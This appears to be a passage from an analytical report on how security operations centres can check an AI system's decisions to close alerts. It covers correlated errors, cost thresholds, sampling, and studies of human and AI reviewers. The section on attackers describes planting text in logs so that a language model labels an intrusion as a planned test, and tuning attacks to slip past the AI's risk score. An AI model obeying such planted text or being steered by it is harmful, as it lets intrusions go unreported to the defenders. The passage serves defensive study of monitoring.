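The table stops at 0.69 because the number of threats both checkers miss cannot exceed the number the AI misses. At that point, the second check misses every threat the AI missed, so it finds no false closures, even though it still catches 90% of all real threats. A SOC therefore cannot use a vendor's claim that its product catches 90% of attacks to judge how well the product would check another system's closures. The SOC needs to know how the product performs on the threats that the first system closed.

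The check also adds false escalations, about 4,745 a year if it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless events that the AI closed. That would nearly double the number of escalations reaching the Tier 2 analysts. Investigations took an average of 75 minutes in Prophet Security's survey, so the added ones would take about 5,900 hours a year, the work of more than three full-time analysts. An independent check would produce about 1,050 false escalations for each extra threat it caught, and a check with φ = 0.5 would produce about 3,900.

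Correlation between the second check and the AI would help if it extended to false alarms. The check would then add fewer new escalations, because the AI would already have escalated many of the same harmless events.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The classic test of whether separate work produces independent errors comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers had already used two-version systems in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed. The calculations behind such systems assumed that different teams would make different mistakes.

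Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

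Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on only 9,656 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Two of the programs, written at different universities, show how shared errors can weaken a second check. One failed on 97 inputs. The other failed on only 0.23% of all inputs, so if their errors had been independent, it should have got essentially all of those 97 right, but it failed on 94 of them.

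The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone go wrong in the same places. They also suggested that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

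Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged in the original paper that the experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it was useless.

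Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the tool often made no difference. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both had failed at least once, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

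Combining the programs still helped, though less than it would have if their errors had not been correlated. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit remains when failures overlap. Across 224 programming problems and 12 models, majority voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, it achieved 24% to 27%. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. In the invented SOC, a check with φ = 0.5 catches 1.2 extra threats instead of 4.5, or 27% of the benefit of an independent check. The study tested programming rather than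 judging alerts, but its results suggest that a φ of 0.5 is not an absurdly pessimistic assumption when one language model checks another.

A reviewer and an AI system in a SOC may be less independent than the programmers in these experiments were. The programmers shared little more than a specification and some worked examples, while a reviewer and an AI system often look at the same logs, and the reviewer may also have read the AI's summary. A second channel and a blind first judgment both reduce what the reviewer and the AI share, which is the main reason to expect a lower φ. A SOC would have to measure how much lower.

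### The escalation threshold

A second check costs money every time, but it prevents a loss only if the AI's closure is wrong and the check catches the mistake. Let p be the probability that an alert the AI wants to close is a real threat, C_review the cost of the check and C_miss the cost of a missed attack. The expected benefit of the check is p × d × C_miss. The check is worth making when this is more than C_review, which means when:

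p > C_review / (d·C_miss)

Suppose a check costs $50, a missed attack costs $500,000 and d is 0.9. The threshold is then 1 in 9,000. The average closure has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being a real threat, so it does not get a second check. If a missed attack costs $5 million, the threshold drops to 1 in 90,000 and the average closure is worth checking.

| Cost of a missed attack | Threshold with an independent check (d = 0.9) | Threshold with φ = 0.5 (d ≈ 0.25) |
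|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 9,000: do not check the average closure | 1 in 2,500: do not check |
| $5 million | 1 in 90,000: check | 1 in 25,000: check, but only just |

The yearly totals lead to the same conclusions. Checking all 94,910 closures would cost about $4.7 million. An independent check would prevent 4.5 missed attacks, saving $2.25 million if each missed attack costs $500,000, or $22.5 million if each costs $5 million. A correlated check would save about $0.6 million or $6.2 million. Even at the higher figure, the correlated check would no longer save money overall if the cost per check rose from $50 to about $65.

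The cost of a second check includes the follow-up work it creates. If a $50 check wrongly escalates one harmless event in 20, and each escalation takes $100 of a Tier 2 analyst's time, the check costs $55 on average. The base rate matters even more. If 10 rather than 100 of the 100,000 alerts were real threats (Yang and colleagues measured the lower rate), only about 1 closure in 190,000 would be false. A $55 check on the average closure would then not pay for itself, even if a missed attack cost $5 million.

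Chowdhury and Tanvir use a similar formula for their simulated escalations. They escalate an event when the probability of an attack is at least C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of escalating a harmless event and C_FN is the cost of closing a real attack. They leave out d, which amounts to assuming that every escalated attack is caught. With costs of $50 and $500,000, their formula gives a threshold of 1 in 10,001, almost exactly what the formula with d gives for a perfect check. Their own threshold is much higher, about 1 in 11, because they assume that a missed attack costs only ten times as much as a false escalation. With that ratio, hardly any of the invented SOC's closures would qualify for a second check.

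Medicine has used this kind of reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without the risk of further tests above the upper one. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the decision. A SOC can also be sure enough to act before it checks, particularly if the action is easy to undo. In Pell's case, the analyst blocked the account and phoned her four minutes later.

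#### Choosing which closures to check

Closures vary in risk. Suppose the SOC can identify the riskiest tenth from signs such as an unregistered device or a failed log search, and that this tenth contains four of the five false closures. About 1 in 2,400 of these 9,491 cases is then a real threat, well above the threshold of 1 in 9,000. Checking them independently would cost about $475,000 and prevent 3.6 missed attacks, avoiding $1.8 million in losses at the lower cost per missed attack. Checking the other 85,419 would cost $4.3 million and prevent only $450,000 in losses.

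Mandatory escalation rules are useful when they select closures that are more likely to be wrong (high p) or that would do more harm if wrong (high C_miss). A rule for missing evidence does the first, and a rule for payroll or administrators' accounts does the second. A rule that does neither takes analysts' time that would be better used elsewhere.

The correlated check would only about break even on the riskiest tenth, costing the same $475,000 and preventing about $490,000 in losses. If a SOC can afford only a few thousand checks a year, making them more independent may do more good than making more of them. A $150 phone call with a d of 0.9 would be a better use of money than a $50 rereading of the same log with a d of 0.25, because the call costs three times as much but catches 3.6 times as many of the AI's mistakes.

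### What a random sample of closures can show

The review procedure rechecks a random sample of closed cases, but false closures are so rare that the sample may miss them all. If the invented SOC draws 1,000 of its 94,910 closures at random, the sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of the five false closures.

A clean sample sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate of false closures is r, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is about (1 − r)ⁿ. We can be 95% confident that the rate is below r if this chance is 5% or less, which takes about 3/r reviews (the "rule of three"). With a clean sample of 1,000, we can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 closures are false. In the invented SOC, this would allow up to 285 false closures a year, more than the number of real threats.

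Showing that the false-closure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews that find no false closures. At $50 each, these would cost $1.5 million. Although the true rate is only about half the limit, a sample of 30,000 would have an 85% chance of including at least one of the five false closures. The SOC would then need to review even more cases to show that the rate is below the limit. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow nine false closures a year, which means the AI would miss about 9% of the real threats.

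These figures assume that the reviewers never make mistakes. Reviewers who miss the same threats as the AI will approve false closures in the sample, so the sample will appear to contain fewer of them than it does.

Random samples are much better at measuring common faults. If 2% of closures rest on a claim that the cited record doesn't support, reviewing 1,000 closures would find about 20. Most of those 20 will still be correct, because most alerts are harmless, but the SOC learns what its AI gets wrong and can fix it before it matters.

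The SOC can also draw more of its sample from the closures it considers risky. If it took all 1,000 at random from the riskiest tenth, it would have about a 36% chance of including at least one of the four false closures there, instead of 5%. It should still sample some of the remaining closures, because its judgment of risk could be wrong.

### What 200 seeded test cases can show

If the hypothetical SOC plants 200 test cases in its queue over a year, it will have twice as many threats to learn from as real attacks will provide.

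An AI that misses 5% of threats would miss about 10 of the 200 threats. From that result, the SOC could be 95% confident that the AI's true miss rate on cases of this kind is between roughly 2.5% and 9%. If the AI caught all 200, the SOC could use the rule of three to conclude, with the same confidence, that the miss rate is below 1.5%. A random sample of closures would have to be impractically large to give such a precise estimate.

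The same test cases can also measure how well the second check catches the AI's mistakes. The SOC gives its reviewers the 10 test cases that the AI closed, without saying that they are tests. If the reviewers' errors are independent of the AI's, they should catch about nine. If φ is 0.5, they should catch only two or three. Ten cases are enough to distinguish these two outcomes, but not a d of 0.9 from a d of 0.7. For a better estimate of φ, the reviewers should also judge the test cases that the AI caught, which would show their overall miss rate.

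The measured miss rate is reliable only if the test cases resemble real attacks. Suppose 80 of the invented SOC's 100 real threats are of familiar kinds and the AI misses one, while the other 20 are unfamiliar and it misses four. If the SOC simulates only familiar attacks, it will measure a miss rate of about 1%, although the true rate is 5%. Adding more test cases of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around the 1% estimate without bringing it closer to 5%.

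Axelsson raised a similar objection to an early evaluation of intrusion detection systems, because the developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data. To reduce this problem, a SOC can ask people outside the team to design test cases and can rebuild cases from attacks on other organisations. It should also report the miss rate separately for each type of attack. If it plants 10 cases of one type and catches them all, the true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 26%.

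The programming experiments also show how little passing 200 tests can prove. Knight and Leveson accepted only programs that had passed 200 tests, as did Ron and colleagues, yet the worst program in each study later failed on about 1% of inputs. A program with that failure rate has about a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Inputs a SOC rarely knows

A SOC knows how many alerts its AI closes, and it can time its reviewers to work out what a check costs. It can also count false escalations. The other inputs are harder to obtain:

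- **The number of real threats.** The SOC sees only those that somebody caught. If it has caught 95 and its seeded test cases suggest a miss rate of 5%, it can estimate a total of 100, but this estimate has all the weaknesses of the test cases.
- **The probability that a particular closure is wrong.** An AI system may give a confidence score, but a score of 99.9% is useful here only if about 1 in 1,000 alerts with that score turn out to be real threats. Chowdhury and Tanvir could adjust their scores because their data came with the right answers. A SOC's closed tickets mostly do not.
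- **The cost of a missed attack.** One intruder may do nothing before someone notices, while another may shut down a factory. A SOC may not know this cost to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error in the cost moves the threshold tenfold.
- **The chance that the second check catches what the AI missed.** Going from an independent check to one with φ = 0.5 moves the threshold by a factor of 3.6.

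Independence is especially hard to confirm for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming it at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A SOC's failure rates are much higher, but independence is still hard to confirm from real cases. If its two checks were independent, the invented SOC would have one joint miss every two years and no immediate way of noticing it.

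A SOC can still use the threshold by trying low and high values for each uncertain input. If signs on an administrator's account put the chance of a real threat at 1 in 1,000, a second check is worthwhile under every combination in the threshold table. If an alert on an isolated test machine has a 1 in 500,000 chance of being real, a check is not worthwhile under any of them. Better estimates matter for the closures in between, where the decision depends on the assumptions.

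## Experiments with people reviewing AI advice

A SOC rarely knows how often its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by deciding in advance when the AI will be wrong and counting how many people notice.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting a system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to it. Underreliance, the opposite mistake, is ignoring correct advice. When an AI recommends closing alerts, overreliance leads to false closures and underreliance to false escalations. Most of the experiments used volunteers and tasks very unlike security work, so a SOC should not use their percentages in its own calculations. The experiments are more useful for comparing different ways of presenting advice.

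### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment and makes a person reason about the case. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. The blind first judgment in the review procedure is another example.

Much of the later work on cognitive forcing and AI cites an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different ingredient.

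Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- They answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how people did on the first part of the task, finding the right ingredient to replace.

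| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The middle row is equivalent to d, the chance that a reviewer catches an AI mistake. People working alone correctly answered about half of the questions the AI got wrong. When they could see the AI's wrong answer and its explanation, they answered only 8% correctly. Forcing recovered a little less than half of that loss.

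Forcing did not improve overall performance, which suggests that it made people slightly worse when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that, when it was correct, roughly 67% of answers were right with forcing, compared with about 72% for people who had only explanations. This trade-off would matter in a SOC, where rejecting a slightly larger share of correct closures can mean thousands more false escalations. The nutrition experiment counted every wrong answer equally, but a SOC may accept many false escalations to prevent one false closure.

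The experiment gives only general support for the blind first judgment. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation was one of the three forcing designs, and the researchers found no significant differences among them. Fewer than 50 people on average used each design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they reached their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

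The benefit also depended on people's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people with both high and low need for cognition find the right ingredient. But on the complete answer, which also required the best replacement, those with a high need improved from 2% to 11%, while those with a low need went from 3% to 6%, a rise that could have been due to chance.

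The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A SOC that chooses a review screen by asking analysts which they prefer may therefore choose one that leads them to catch fewer mistakes.

### Making a check easier than the task

Explanations did little to protect people in the nutrition experiment, but they can help when they make a mistake easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five studies that tested this, in which a total of 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The idea behind the studies is that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort and risk of the alternatives.

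One study varied the difficulty of the maze, two varied the difficulty of the explanation, and another varied the money participants could earn. All of these affected overreliance. A fifth study estimated how much people valued different explanations, using a method from psychology that puts a value on avoiding mental effort. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone.

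A maze suits this kind of check because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. A reviewer can check a written explanation of why a login is harmless only by going back to the logs, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

Links to the original records should reduce that work. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review experiments on whether people notice false statements by AI systems. Citing sources tended to reduce reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, such a warning did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail worked better in tests on three kinds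 of task.

This evidence supports two parts of the provenance check: attaching a record to every claim, and telling reviewers about known faults, such as accepting travel confirmations from a suspect account. But Blanchard and colleagues note that people can attempt a check without finding the error, and that most of the experiments measured people's decisions, not how they checked. A link would have taken Pell's reviewer straight to the travel reply, but a reviewer who only clicked it could easily have been reassured.

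### Experiments where forcing did not help

Later experiments make forcing look less dependable. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants who used a biased AI to help them make decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the three reduced the bias the AI introduced, and that the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

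An earlier experiment on similar decisions found that changing the form of the advice worked better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. They showed no bias without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged features of the case, without a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. A SOC could apply this by having its AI report "unregistered device, payroll access" without recommending "close", at least until the reviewer has written a verdict. Nobody in the experiment had to find a hidden threat, so the benefit for security is a guess.

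Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them at certain points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate AI monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning alone reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures.

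The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed for the recommendation, but they did not measure attention. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects, and participants faced no real consequences for choosing a bad hotel on an imaginary trip. More surprisingly, 80% of participants never reported a manipulative message, even though the warnings changed what some of them did. A SOC that counts how often reviewers report a problem with the AI's advice may therefore misjudge how much the advice influences them.

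The question a forcing step asks also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks and reviewed the AI's plan before deciding whether its draft was ready. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

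The four questions in the provenance check resemble the exercise that worked, because they are about what has to be true for the evidence to support the verdict. But the result is also evidence against assuming that more steps always make a review better, and the experiments have not tested the procedure's seven steps together. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a very similar sequence for accountants: an independent estimate, AI output with links to its sources, a structured check and a written conclusion. They have not tested whether it improves accountants' judgment either. They warn that mandatory checks can become a formality, and that a mistaken first estimate can become an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. For example, an analyst who writes "close" before seeing the AI's correct warning might defend that answer.

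Some studies even found that forcing made automation bias worse, according to *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in human decisions. Overall, the evidence supports trying a blind first judgment and measuring the results, but it doesn't give a SOC good reason to assume that this will work.

### Experiments with security tasks

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested people on two security tasks, first without a language model and then with one they could question. In the phishing task, 34 people from various academic and office backgrounds judged whether emails were fraudulent, and some of them used the model first. In the intrusion task, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity judged whether records of network traffic showed an attack. None of the 24 was a professional analyst or had practical experience of the task.

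The researchers reported recall, which falls when real threats are missed, and precision (the share of flagged cases that were real threats), which falls when there are false alarms. Missed threats are the equivalent of false closures.

| | Threats missed | Flags that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing: people alone | 9% | 27% |
| Phishing: people with AI | 6% | 23% |
| Phishing: AI alone | 0% | 40% |
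| Intrusions: people alone | 41% | 27% |
| Intrusions: people with AI | 25% | 22% |
| Intrusions: AI alone | 50% | 0% |

People improved on both measures in both tasks. In the intrusion task, they also missed fewer attacks with the AI than either they or the AI missed alone, so people and the AI must have made some different mistakes. But the sample was tiny. Each person judged only two traffic records in each phase, one of them an attack, so the fall from 41% to 25% amounts to about four fewer missed attacks. Everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

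Across the two tasks, the AI's correct advice led people to change a wrong answer 28 times. In eight cases, people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and in 14 they ignored correct advice and stayed wrong. In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the AI were almost five times as high when its answer sounded definite as when it sounded hesitant (logistic regression coefficient of 1.57). A SOC could fairly easily remove confident wording from the AI's summaries, but the researchers did not test this.

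The experiment used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but reviewers would then have less practice at noticing mistakes. The experiment also contained as many threats as harmless cases, so reviewers could stay suspicious much more easily than in a real SOC.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, studied 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation, explained in one of four styles, and everyone saw four alerts in each style.

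| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| "What if" conditions that would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence score with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. This is a concern because most SOC agents produce written reasons. From the "what if" explanations, people learned, for example, that the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. People were more accurate with these explanations than with written reasons, but found them the most tiring.

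The difference between the best and worst styles is 17 percentage points, or less than one alert per person. Rajhans reports only overall accuracy, so the better styles could have reduced false escalations without catching any more threats. Participants always had an explanation, and Rajhans does not state how often the AI's recommendation was wrong. Participants spent roughly 20 seconds per alert, which is closer to reading a summary than to investigating a case. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the guidelines drawn from the study preliminary.

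### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening offers much larger trials of a similar problem. Radiologists read hundreds of X-ray images a week, and most show no cancer. Many programmes therefore have two radiologists read every examination independently and discuss it further if needed. Even so, screening detected only about 70% of cancers in the German programme, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

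The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could be used to decide which examinations needed a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings while reading.

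With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51) according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Among about 53,000 women, that is roughly 75 more cancers. False positives did not increase significantly, and the radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

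Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that radiologists missed fewer, so the researchers waited to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next appointment. These are the closest equivalent in screening to a false closure that later comes to light. The group with AI support had 12% fewer interval cancers, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse than double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

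Some interval cancers, which are found between scheduled screenings, grow after the last screening, so not all of them were missed. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine 119 Swiss cases and found that 37 might have been missed. A SOC has the same difficulty when it reviews closed alerts after a breach, because some contained enough evidence to escalate while others looked harmless by any reasonable standard.

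MASAI is good evidence for concentrating second checks on risky cases. In Norwegian records, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had only one reader. The gap is partly due to tumours that were not yet visible, but correlated errors between radiologists and the AI may also contribute.

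An AI can also give a high score because of the wrong feature. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers with the AI's markings. The AI had marked the correct place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A radiologist who examines the wrong spot and finds nothing may become more confident that the image is clear. An analyst could make the same mistake when an AI escalates the right alert for the wrong reason.

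The trial does not support letting AI close alerts by itself, because at least one radiologist read every examination. It also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and an examination the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This closely resembles a blind first judgment followed by a mandatory escalation rule, and it worked better than conventional reading. The AI also did about as well as a radiologist when it replaced one of the two readers. Even the AI alone was non-inferior to the standard two radiologists, detecting 0.98 times as many cancers, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. That is the best result for autonomous closure in these trials, but it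 comes from an AI with one narrow job, in a programme that could check the results against biopsies.

In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each examination, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without it. Recalls for further tests did not change significantly. Single reading is closer to the practice in most SOCs, where an alert usually gets one reader at most.

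### Wrong suggestions and rare targets

These trials measured AI that was usually helpful, while *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when it is wrong. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

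Experience therefore helped, but when the advice was bad, these specialists still got more than half of the images wrong on a task they did for a living. This makes it hard to blame the nutrition experiment's result on inattentive online workers. It is also a reason to give the most consequential closures to senior analysts, provided that they see the evidence before the AI's verdict.

Real threats are also rare, which makes them easier to miss even without AI. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner and to answer "no" more readily.

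Trained professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

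Searching an image is different from investigating an alert, and no experiment described here tested a target as rare as a false closure in the invented SOC, at about 1 in 19,000. Still, the direction of the effect suggests that catch rates on ordinary shifts would be lower than in the phishing and intrusion experiments, where half the cases were threats.

A SOC should spread seeded test cases thinly among ordinary closures, as the hospital study did. If reviewers receive the test cases in one batch, threats will suddenly be common and the reviewers will perform better than usual. Adding more test cases might make analysts more alert, which would be useful, but their measured miss rate would then apply only while the extra cases continued.

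### What changes when there is an attacker

The screening trials show that a programme can sharply cut its second readings without detecting fewer cancers, as long as it selects the risky cases for them. SOCs are also short of expert time, so the approach is worth copying, but they have fewer ways to find out whether it is working. Cancer was present in at least 5 of every 1,000 women in MASAI, about 50 times the share of alerts linked to attacks in the large SOC that Yang and colleagues measured. An untreated tumour also tends to be discovered eventually, whereas an intruder may copy files, delete the logs and leave undetected.

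The biggest difference from cancer screening is that attackers can adapt to how alerts are screened. In MASAI, a risk score that identified most cancers one month could be expected to do so the next. An attacker who learns that a SOC glances only once at low-scoring alerts has a reason to make an attack score low. They can buy the same security product and adjust their tools until it reports nothing unusual. They can also log in during office hours from an IP address near the victim's home, or write text into a log that leads a language model to classify the event as a planned test.

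Estimates based on past cases are less reliable when attackers adapt. If a SOC checks only the closures that its AI scores as riskiest, attackers who adapt to the score will move more of their activity to the closures that nobody checks a second time. The errors of different checkers may also become more closely correlated, because an attack refined against one model may fool another model, or a person reading that model's summary.

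An attacker can also exploit the rare-target effect by setting off hundreds of harmless alerts of one kind. Reviewers learn that these alerts are never worth their time, and the attacker can then launch a real attack that sets off the same kind of alert.

A SOC should therefore not rely on the AI's score alone to decide which cases get a second look. An attacker who can influence how suspicious a payroll login appears would still have to break into whatever holds the list of critical systems to remove payroll from it. Some second checks should go to randomly chosen low-scoring closures, so that no kind of attack is certain to escape a second look. The SOC also needs to update its seeded test cases as attackers change their methods. Airport security faces a similar contest with smugglers, but nobody had tried to hide the tools that volunteers looked for in the luggage experiment.

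## Experiments in which another AI does the checking

A phone call like the one to Ruth Pell takes an analyst several minutes, while a second language model could reread every closure at little cost. But this check does badly on the independence test for a second channel, because it usually reads the same logs as the first system, often through the same tools, and may even run on the same model. It could still prevent some false closures if it examines the first system's claims instead of accepting them, doesn't repeat its mistake and has some way to change the decision.

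Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly with models that review program code or do simulated office work.

### Whether models check the evidence they receive

Language models often review code with help from a static analyser, software that inspects a program without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when the analyser is wrong. They asked models whether individual functions (self-contained pieces of a program) contained a security vulnerability. The functions came from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs real vulnerable functions with the developers' fixed versions.

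The model received each function along with notes from an analyser that the researchers had built. Some notes were assurances that the code already contained a safety check, such as a test that a number is not negative before the program uses it to look something up. Others were alarms that a check was missing. The researchers then falsified some notes, giving vulnerable functions false assurances that the missing check existed and fixed functions false alarms that the new check was missing. A model could detect any false note by reading the function. One false note cited a check on line 12, but that line contained only an instruction to exit.

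A false assurance resembles a bad reason for closing an alert, and a false alarm resembles a bad reason for escalating one. They had opposite effects on deepseek-chat, the model the researchers studied most.

| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions it flagged (false notes were assurances) | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed functions it cleared (false notes were alarms) | 67% | 79% |

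The false alarms sent the model to the right line, where it found the check they wrongly described as missing, and it cleared the function more often than when it had true notes. The false assurances seem to have led it to stop looking.

Some models flag nearly every function as vulnerable, so a false alarm cannot push them much further. To reduce this problem, Liu and Gao measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

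asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

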